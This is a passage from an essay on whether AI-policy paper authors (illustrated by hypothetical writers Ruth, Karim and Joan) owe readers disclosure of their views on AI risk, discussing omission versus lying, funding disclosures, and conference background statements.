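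Soares might still find the sentence too timid. If Karim thinks disaster is more likely than not, "could" understates his view, and readers will understand what kind of danger he means but underestimate it. Karim could fix this by writing "probably would" and citing a fuller argument.

Joan is the difficult case, because her readers learn exactly as much as Ruth's do. If the paper calls racing the main danger from AI, Ruth is sincere and Joan is lying. If it claims only that racing shortens tests, both are sincere, and Joan's fault is an omission. How serious the omission is depends on what readers will do with the paper. It makes almost no difference to someone who wants figures on testing periods, but a funder choosing between diplomacy and alignment research would miss the consideration that Joan herself thinks most important.

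If somebody asks after the talk whether the agreement would be enough, Ruth can say what she thinks and Karim can point to his sentence. But Joan must either reveal what she left out or mislead the questioner.

She may have good reasons to keep her beliefs private. She might be a student who fears ridicule, or she might be unsure of her own view. She could still include Karim's sentence, which does not reveal how worried she is. All three authors owe readers an accurate account of what their remedy would leave unsolved, but they don't have to disclose their fears to give one.

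### Funding and affiliation

Many authors already disclose their funding or affiliations. Chan and colleagues name their funders in the paper on agency. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list an affiliation with Google DeepMind and money from a Schmidt Sciences programme. Stix and Maas report that one of them was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI and the other worked at CSER. They do not report which danger either of them ranked first.

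Details of funding and affiliation help readers spot a financial interest or loyalty to an employer. They are a poor guide to belief, since Ruth and Joan could share an office and a grant but believe different things. Readers may wrongly assume that Ruth is hiding a fear of rogue AI if they recognise the funder, and they will learn nothing about Joan if they don't.

An author's other publications can show a concern that a paper leaves out. David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES, which is openly about extinction, and three years later helped direct the FAccT paper on agency, which doesn't use the word "extinction". Anyone who looked him up could find his views, so it would be unfair to accuse him of concealing them. But most readers don't look up authors, and a paper with 22 authors may have no single concern behind it.

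The background statements that AIES and FAccT invite would be a good place to say that some of a paper's authors fear loss of control and others do not. Requiring such declarations would be a mistake, because reviewers might reject papers for their authors' beliefs. The organisers could instead ask every author who proposes a remedy to name the most serious related danger the remedy would not address. Ruth, Karim and Joan would all have to answer, as would an ethics researcher whose real aim was to stop a technology altogether.
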